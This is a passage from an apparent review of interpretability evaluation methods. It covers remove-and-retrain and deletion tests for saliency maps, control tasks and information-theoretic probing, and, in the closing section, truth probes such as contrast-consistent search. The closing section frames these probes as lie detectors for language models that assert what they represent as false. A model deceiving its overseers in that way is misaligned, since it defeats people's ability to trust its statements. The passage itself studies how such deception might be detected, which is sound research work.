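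| VarGrad on the gradient | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

Hooker and colleagues report that the three basic methods did worse than the random ranking at every level on every dataset. Their figures support this except at 10% removal, where guided backpropagation beat the random ranking by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three datasets. Plain SmoothGrad produces cleaner-looking maps than the gradient, but it was no better than a single map, and it was worse when applied to the gradient and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat everything else by a wide margin.

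SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two winners, are nearly the same method. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients, which is that same average minus the square of the average gradient, and the average gradient is usually small. Plain SmoothGrad averages the gradients without squaring them, so opposite signs cancel. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 5, −5, 4 and −4 in four noisy copies and another has 1 each time. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 20.5 and 1. The published description of SmoothGrad doesn't include the squaring, but the open-source code squares by default, so people who used the code got a method that does much better on ROAR than the one in the paper.

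### Worse than random isn't uninformative

A map that carried no information would do about as well as the random ranking, but some maps did far worse. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 66.65% on intact images, 38.12% after removing 90% of pixels at random, and 65.02% after removing the 90% that SmoothGrad ranked highest. The 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked *lowest* were therefore enough to identify most birds, which is very unlikely to be an accident.

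The basic maps probably did worse than random because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels with strongly negative gradients were removed last. A negative gradient only means that the class score rises when the pixel's value falls, and such a pixel can matter as much as any other. When Hooker and colleagues squared the maps before ranking, all three did slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points at 90% removal. The squared ranking is the fairer test of the original saliency method, which displays absolute values. The finding that gradient maps are worse than guessing therefore applies only to the signed ranking.

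The companion test, which keeps the top pixels, gives a different order again. With only the top 10% of each ImageNet picture left, guided backpropagation was the best of the methods in the table above at 71.03% accuracy, the random ranking got 63.60%, and SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient got 63.25%. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because most methods scored too close together for it to distinguish them well. But its ordering on ImageNet is nearly the reverse of the ROAR ordering, which matters when judging which map is right. A plausible explanation is that scattered pixels leave a rough sketch of the whole scene, whether they are kept in this test or spared in ROAR, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to pick out whole objects.

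### Two identical pixels

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose images have four pixels, A to D. A and B are both 1 in every picture of a cat and both 0 in every picture of a dog, while C and D are noise. If the trained network answers "cat" whenever A is 1 and ignores the other pixels, the correct explanation marks only A.

| Pixels replaced by a constant | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after retraining |
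|---|---|---|
| A (correct explanation) | 50% | 100% |
| C (wrong explanation) | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

After A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B, so the ROAR curve stays flat even though the explanation was right. Worse, a map that wrongly gives B the same score as A gets the best possible ROAR curve, because ROAR then removes both copies first. The deletion test, which uses the original network, immediately distinguishes the correct explanation from the wrong one.

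Hooker and colleagues discuss redundancy and expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of a redundant input is removed. They exclude models that ignore some of their inputs, for which the map should be recomputed after each retraining, but hold that ROAR remains valid for deep networks, where every input can contribute. If the network in the example had split its weight between A and B, a correct map would indeed mark both. But real networks may fall anywhere between ignoring one copy and using both, and photographs contain many near-duplicate pixels, as the 63.53% accuracy after random removal shows.

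The ROAR paper's own demonstration that retraining is necessary has the same ambiguity. It used synthetic data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

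However, all 16 inputs also contained a shared disturbance, and a model can use an input without signal to cancel it. Suppose x₁ = s + n, x₂ = 2s + n and x₃ = n, where s is the signal and n the disturbance. A model that computes x₁ − x₃ gets s exactly. Deleting x₃ ruins this model, even though x₃ alone contains no information about s, while a retrained model can switch to x₂ − x₁ and lose nothing. The fall without retraining therefore probably reflected, at least in part, the original model's real reliance on the deleted inputs, and ROAR's flat curve correctly showed that the data still held enough information without them.

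*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes ROAR as a test of whether the marked features matter for learning over the entire dataset. ROAR can't evaluate a single attribution map, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, because each accuracy score comes from a network trained on thousands of modified images.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, add that removing pixels entirely hides differences between maps. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, a network can tell them apart until both pixels are gone, so maps with scores (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same ROAR result. They propose shifting the whole image against the direction of the saliency map, then using a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to make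 it look natural again. This avoids the dependence on single pixels, but makes the result depend on the image generator.

### The shape of the hole gives the answer away

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the experimenter paints over the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The retrained network can then score 100% from the position of the paint alone, so the good map gets the worst possible ROAR result.

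Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who give this example, separate the two sources of information with an identity. Write x′ for the modified image, C for the class, M for the mask (the record of which pixels were removed), and I for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

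I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape, and the third subtracts the part of that information that the modified image doesn't reveal. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels are plain background, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1 bit. The paint makes the mask easy to see, so the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, all from the mask.

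Rong and colleagues also found significant leakage on real data with popular attribution methods. The leakage keeps accuracy up, which makes a map look worse when the experimenter removes the most relevant pixels first and better when the least relevant pixels go first. This would help explain why the two orders so often lead to opposite rankings, including the reversal on ImageNet above.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a value interpolated from its surroundings plus some noise, so that a network can't easily tell which pixels were removed. With this filling, the rankings from the two removal orders agreed much better. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so ROAD omits it, which saves up to 99% of the computation. As Park and colleagues note, the filling relies on properties of images, so it can't be used on other data.

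### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal that both ignore the network. One deletes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained accuracies were:

| Removed at random | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
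| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole missing wing. ROAR therefore rates a random rectangle as an excellent explanation, even though the rectangle doesn't explain anything about how the network classifies images.

They then smoothed saliency maps, either with a Gaussian blur or by giving each pixel the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Smoothing uses only the map, not the network or the image, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it can't increase the map's information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 74 of 81 comparisons for the neighbourhood maximum and 76 for the blur. With ROAD the counts were 76 and 78. The comparisons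 covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and removal of 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Across the unsmoothed maps, a simple measure of roughness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which the maps lose all information about the model but score better on ROAR. An image has two pixels, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and the label equals the first pixel. A map points to the pixel the model is said to rely on, which is the first or the second with equal probability, so removing the marked pixel destroys the label information half the time. If every map is replaced with one that always points to the first pixel, the maps no longer contain any information about the model, but removal destroys the label information every time, so the ROAR score improves.

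A step that adds no information can still make an estimate more accurate, as averaging several readings from a poor thermometer does, so the theorem does not rule out that blurring improves a map. If nearby pixels tend to matter together, blurring a noisy map may bring it closer to the truth, and the better score would then reflect a real improvement. The 81 comparisons also count only the direction of each change, and many of the changes were small. The random rectangle is better evidence because its score comes only from its shape.

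Mask shape also matters for the two winners in the original ROAR study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods removed whole objects, and part of the methods' lead must come from removing those pixels in one piece. Shape probably doesn't explain all of it. On Birdsnap, removing just 10% of the pixels with SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation cut accuracy from 66.65% to 38.80%, while on CUB-200, removing a random rectangle of that size lowered accuracy by only about ten points more than removing scattered pixels. This comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ. A proper test would compare each map with random masks of the same shape and size.

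### What counts as a removed pixel?

Every such metric needs a substitute value for the missing pixels, often called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used the deletion metric to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated the test with 11 kinds of baseline, including noise, black, the mean colour, shuffled patches and images with altered frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on which baseline they used.

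The cause is visible in a linear model. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with inputs (10, 1) and weights (1, 3). Replacing an input with zero changes the output by 10 for the first and 3 for the second, so the first looks more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second looks more important. Zero filling gives the same ranking as gradient × input, and noise gives the same ranking as the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models, where integrated gradients and RISE are also optimal for zero filling and SmoothGrad is also optimal for noise. An experimenter who wants to favor a method can often find a fill that does so. Even without that intent, a method that uses black as its baseline has an advantage when the evaluation fills with black.

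Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues show that this stability is not reassuring. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from a wholly artificial image, and maps score well mainly by quickly getting the network out of the state that image puts it in.

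None of the existing fills for removed pixels both erased information well and kept the image natural, since those that erased more also made stranger images. Several fills were not neutral, and the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the fill. Realistic inpainting fails for another reason. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map marks the snow, but the image generator replaces it with more snow, so the prediction may not change even though the map is right.

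They propose their own fill, an image computed for each network so that it produces zero activation in the last hidden layer. It gave a better trade-off than the other fills on the two measures they chose, though they acknowledge that the optimization isn't guaranteed to find the best such image.

### Metrics that disagree

If the metrics all measured how faithful a map is to the network, they should at least agree with one another. Tomsett and colleagues examined this with tools from psychological testing, treating each image as a judge that ranks the saliency methods. For each metric they computed Krippendorff's alpha,

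α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the judges and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that one image's ranking tells you nothing about the next.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). Their metrics were AOPC in both removal orders and a "faithfulness" score, which replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's saliency. They ran each metric with two fills for the replaced pixels, the dataset mean and random colours. They concluded that the metrics were unreliable for individual maps, varied with details of implementation and did not measure the same underlying quantity. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as one metric's best method often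 being another's worst. One network on one dataset is limited evidence for a general conclusion, but later work on fills and removal order points to the same conclusion.

Some of this disagreement is predictable. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that sharply pick out a small region do well on deletion, and spread-out maps do well on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE leads on insertion and its own new method leads on deletion. It recommends deletion, arguing that the altered images stay closer to real ones. Measurements by Picard and colleagues support that argument, but it is still awkward that researchers choose among metrics whose winners they can predict.

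### Removing words and retraining again

In the example with identical pixels, one could compute a new map after each retraining. Once A is removed, the new network depends on B, so a correct method marks B, and removing B lowers accuracy to 50%. If a method marks noise pixels, repeating the process still doesn't lower accuracy. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applies this idea to text with recursive ROAR, which masks the tokens the method ranks highest, retrains the model, recomputes the importance scores, and masks more tokens. In a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", the two words correspond to A and B.

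The experiments covered a small recurrent network with attention and RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type transformer, with five random seeds and 95% confidence intervals. The paper counts an importance measure as faithful if accuracy falls below the curve for random masking, and as unfaithful otherwise. This rule is safer than it would be for ordinary ROAR, because redundancy is less likely to hide a correct explanation. But the result now describes the method's performance across a series of networks, and only the first of them is the network being explained.

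Recursive ROAR takes a manageable amount of compute for small models. The paper rules it out for SHAP, which scores a word by its average effect over combinations of the other words and needs exponentially more compute as texts get longer. It also describes recursive ROAR as difficult for large language models such as T5, which are hard to fine-tune.

### The claims that changed

Before 2018, a steep fall in the class score as pixels were deleted was taken as proof that a map had found the important ones. Hooker and colleagues overturned that inference by showing that removing random pixels causes nearly the same fall, so a deletion curve isn't enough evidence by itself. They also weakened the case for SmoothGrad, whose cleaner maps had no advantage until the values were squared. They found that the gradient and integrated gradients do no better than chance, but this result applies to signed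 rankings in one removal order and shouldn't count as a general verdict on either method.

Khakzar and colleagues soon used ROAR, together with randomization tests and pixel perturbation, as evidence that their pruning method beat all competitors. They also used ROAR to decide how heavily to prune. Sarpong and Commey still call ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it explicitly controls for distribution shift. It does control for the shift caused by damaging the images, but not for the shape of the holes or for redundant pixels. A method tuned to do well on ROAR may therefore succeed simply because it cuts out compact pieces. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness next to its score, which at least lets readers see how much of a method's lead could be due to smoothness.

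A good ROAR score therefore supports the claim that the marked pixels contain information about the label that the rest of the image doesn't provide, as long as the map also beats random masks of similar shape. It is only indirect evidence that the original network used those pixels. Deleting the pixels and running the original network is the right test of that claim, and the result is useful if it holds across several ways of filling in the deleted pixels.

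Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that avoids removal. The experimenter plants a known shortcut in the training texts, such as a word that always accompanies one label, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the saliency method ranks that word near the top. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer in advance, as Yona and Greenfeld did when they added shapes to digits. However, a planted word is a much simpler cue than most of what a network learns. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build images with known correct maps. They could do it only with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to the larger network.

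## Does a probe's accuracy show what a representation contains?

Saliency maps score the input, while claims about a network's internal layers usually rest on probes. A probe that correctly labels the part of speech of 97% of the words in new sentences does not by itself show that the layer encodes part of speech. The probe is also trained, and the results with the random BERT showed that a probe can learn a good deal from an untrained network.

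### Why random vectors work so well

Most words almost always have the same part of speech. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* using entropy, the uncertainty of a label in bits. In their English data, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe given only an arbitrary code for each word, with no information about the surrounding sentence, reduced this to 0.64 bits. Knowing the word therefore removes more than 80% of the uncertainty, so a probe does well on any vectors that let it recognize words, even random ones.

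Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes these vectors through two recurrent layers, which add information from the rest of the sentence. A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the first recurrent layer and 96.6% on the second. A linear probe still reached 96.3% when an untrained recurrent network replaced the trained layers.

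### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. They gave each word type (each distinct word) one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often. Every occurrence of the word then carries that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. "Runs" might become a preposition, and it stays one in both "she runs" and "two runs". They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels and computed

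selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If one probe correctly tags 92 of 100 test words on the real task and 62 on the control task, its selectivity is 30 points. Another probe that tags 93 and 90 correctly has a selectivity of 3 points. The second probe is more accurate, but it could have got most of its score by memorizing a tag for each word. Even a probe that memorizes perfectly usually scores below 100% on the control task, because it has to guess the tags of words that were missing from its training data.

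These are the results on ELMo's first layer, where an MLP probe is a classifier with a hidden layer of its own:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorizing random tags. The linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right, so its accuracy doesn't depend only on what the representation contains either. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not make the MLPs more selective on this task. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

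Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edge prediction, where the probe finds each word's grammatical parent. The control task attaches each word type at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words without a hidden layer, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, while an MLP got 92.3% and 93.0%. (Their text gives the unregularized bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their table gives 6.6 and lists 16.7 for the version with dropout.) They accept that an MLP can be the better choice here, because the bilinear probe seems to miss some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

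Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. For part of speech and a linear probe, the scores were:

| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer has the highest accuracy and the second hardly beats a random network, but the second layer is clearly more selective than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, so its 0.6-point accuracy lead over the second layer may come from the probe memorizing words.

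The control scores fit this explanation, but they also show that a layer can be more selective without encoding more grammar. The second layer is more selective because its control accuracy is six points lower, and a layer could lower its control accuracy just by encoding word identity less clearly. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was about equally selective on both layers (6.7 and 6.2), although Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across probes and tasks.

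### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of choosing a weak probe. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the entropy of the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. On average, a probe's cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. A researcher who deliberately weakens the probe gets a worse measurement.

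Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under this definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The same would hold for a random network that keeps sentences distinct. "The layer contains information about part of speech" is then true of nearly every layer, so we can't learn anything about training from it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how easy the information is to extract, and that this notion still needs a rigorous definition.

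They also object to both the structure and the randomness of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. Because the tags are random, the best a probe can do is memorize each word's tag from the training data and give unseen words the most common tag. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorize badly, although people learn much of a language, such as its vocabulary, by memorizing.

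Their alternative leaves the labels alone and degrades the representation. A control function c replaces each vector with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word that ignores its context. The gain is the information that this step loses:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

For English parts of speech, a probe on fixed fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and a probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages, each time by less than 9%. On dependency labels (subject, object and so on), which depend more on context, BERT was ahead in all eleven, by at most 12%.

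In several languages the estimated gain was negative, which the true gain can't be, because c(R) is computed from R and can't contain more information. Pimentel and colleagues had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but the probes on BERT still hadn't extracted everything. The estimates therefore depended on how hard the information was to extract, which the measure was designed to ignore.

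### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to extract labels from a representation. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends a small batch of labels without using a model. Both then train the same probe on that batch, Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total number of bits is the description length.

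Encoding eight labels with four possible values each takes 2 bits per label without a model, or 16 bits in total. With a probe, the first two labels still take 4 bits. If a probe trained on those two assigns a probability of 1/2 to the correct value of each of the next two, they take 1 bit each. If the retrained probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each of the last four, they take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 6.6 bits. Random labels take longer to learn. If the probabilities are 1/4 for the third and fourth labels and 1/2 for the last four, the total is 12 bits, even if the probe eventually fits both sets of labels equally well.

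In ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random control tags, so its selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) was negative. The description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. The higher control accuracy is correct, because a context-free vector identifies the word, which is enough for the control task but not quite enough to tag "love" correctly as a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov therefore go too far in saying that accuracy gives the wrong result here. Description length measures how quickly the probe finds the pattern, and real tags are presumably easier to learn because similar words share them.

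The method separated trained from random networks better than accuracy did. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length was also more stable. Which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random seed. The description length was always shorter for the first layer, although selectivity suggests the opposite order.

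### Scrambling labels or scrambling vectors

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute between control tasks and control functions. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities. A low loss can mean that the representation is rich or that the probe fits well, so the ambiguity that worried Hewitt and Liang is real, although Pimentel and colleagues had called it a false dichotomy. Subtracting a control leaves an error equal to the KL term of the real task minus that of the control. Zhu and Rudzicz prove that this holds whether the control randomizes the labels or the vectors, apart from terms that depend only on the randomization and the label frequencies.

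Zhu and Rudzicz's proof measures selectivity and gain by loss, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. It also assumes that random labels are independent of the representation. In a control task they aren't, because each word has a fixed label and the representation reveals the word. The experimental evidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Over 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlated no better, but that suggests all these rankings were noisy.

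The assumption of independence failed visibly in Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They dispensed with the separate classifier and trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, that makes the language model GPT-2 produce the label itself while its own weights stay fixed. They compared it with two ordinary probes:

| Probe | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 | Part of speech, random GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity |
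|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 13.14% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| MLP | 94.01% | 47.89% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Linear | 89.56% | 38.84% | 48.75% | 40.81 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three probes, but it looks like the ideal probe on the random network, where it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random network, where prompting scored 7.66% and the MLP 45.71%. The control score evidently depends on the network as well as the probe, although it was meant to measure only the probe.

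Li and colleagues trust the random-network result more. But a prefix works through the model's own layers, so it may need trained layers to do anything, including memorize. Its failure on a random network shows that the 94% depends on trained weights. Given the 74% on the control task, it is still unclear how much of the 94% is memorized.

### Containing and using

A probe that passed all these tests would still not show that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built datasets in which a property was useless for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on equally many ordinary pairs, then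 probed both for tense.

Ravichander and colleagues found that networks carried information their task had never required. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.79% after training on data in which tense never varied and 82.93% after ordinary training, against 50% for guessing. The difference was at most three points for all four architectures, including when the number (singular or plural) of the subject or object was held constant instead. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same recurrent network started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense dropped to about 61%, still above chance.

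In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's final activations and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions the probe relied on from every vector. They then trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until linear probes were at most about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For example, if a probe uses only the first number of each vector, the removal turns (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2).

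Removing anything may do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. As a further control, they supplied the correct label as an extra vector and retrained the word-prediction layer, to see whether the property was enough to repair the damage. It mostly was, except for dependency labels. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
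|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries from BERT's representations with accuracy well above the roughly 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information hurt predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it.

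The evidence on dependency labels is much weaker. Removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%. By their own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Hiding the word also qualified the result for phrase boundaries. Removing them now lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with less than half a point for random directions.

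Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to show much about a correlation, but Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 by removing the attention heads on which a property depended. Of their five properties, parts of speech had the highest probe accuracy, but named entities mattered most for predicting text. Most of the increase in loss didn't depend on which heads were removed. Removing 96 of the 144 heads at random raised the loss from 3.42 to 6.94, and removing the heads that mattered for a property raised it to between 7.04 and 7.64.

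### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often run such controls, though usually only some of them. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven models in six languages. They used a control task for part of speech and random networks as baselines for named entities and news topics. They conclude that the probes reflect information in the models rather than memorization by the probes. Selectivity was positive in every layer for five languages but not for Igbo, and for news topics in Luganda some layers did worse than the random baseline. The general conclusion should include both exceptions.

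In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models encode the factors people weigh when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. They trained linear probes on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the scenarios they constructed themselves, they tested each probe on a type of scenario left out of its training data. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90% in the larger models.

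The study compared its probes with three controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, and the real probes generally beat a random projection to 64 dimensions. The third control was a text-only baseline using TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs, with less weight for words that appear in many texts. The probes beat this baseline across most layers in only three of the five models.

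These controls differ greatly in strength. Shuffling breaks every link between text and label, so a probe tested on new examples can hardly score above chance. The comparison catches errors in the experimental procedure, but it can't reveal a probe that relies only on which words appear. Hewitt and Liang designed their consistent random labels to expose such probes. The text-only baseline also addresses that problem, and its results narrow the claim, because in the two smallest models the probes may have found little that word counts wouldn't supply. Yu and colleagues correctly conclude that the factors are decodable in all five models, but their evidence that the activations add something beyond the text-only baseline covers only the three larger ones.

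They also shifted activations along the probes' directions and compared the effect with that of random directions and of directions from shuffled-label probes. Intention and obligation passed this test at 60% and 80% of the way through all five models, which is some evidence that the models use the information the probes detect, even where the text-only comparison was weak.

### Which claims about linguistic layers changed?

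Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, with syntax in lower layers and meaning in higher ones. Li and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 by computing a centre of gravity for each task, which is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer contributes to the task. With an MLP probe they found the same order, from part of speech to coreference (which words refer to the same thing). With a linear probe, three other tasks came before part of speech, and with prompting, part of speech came last.

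The comparison is imperfect because the measure of location changed along with the probe. The MLP's weights came from a learned mixture of layers, while the other two probes' weights came from the attention heads that survived pruning. Even so, the pipeline order is now a narrower claim, because it holds for one way of probing and results from others contradict it.

ELMo's first layer has been claimed to represent part of speech better than its second, but their probe accuracies differ by less than a point, and the direction of the difference can change with the probe's random seed. Description length supports the claim, but selectivity contradicts it. The broader claim that contextual models encode syntax still holds, but for part of speech their advantage over fixed word vectors is small, and in multilingual BERT it was measurable in fewer than half of the languages tested.

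Aduah and Meyer found that selectivity for part of speech is low in early layers, rises through the middle ones and dips slightly at the end. They take this as support for the view that syntax is concentrated in the middle and later layers. But the ELMo results suggest that selectivity would rise somewhat with depth even if the amount of grammatical information stayed the same, because early layers are closest to the word vectors, where memorizing is easiest.

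## Have probes for truth and descriptions of activations survived their controls?

Some researchers want to use probes to detect when a language model asserts a statement that it represents as false. Such a probe could serve as a lie detector for AI systems, but it would be used where nobody has the answers, so people couldn't check it as easily as a probe for parts of speech. Several groups have reported accurate truth probes, and later controls mostly tested whether these had learned to detect truth or something correlated with it in their training data.

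### Finding truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. The researcher writes out each question twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations at the last token of each text. To hide which word each text ends in, the researcher then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

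A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes, over all questions, the sum of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. Nothing in the loss determines whether a high p means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. A useless probe therefore scores about 50% and never less.

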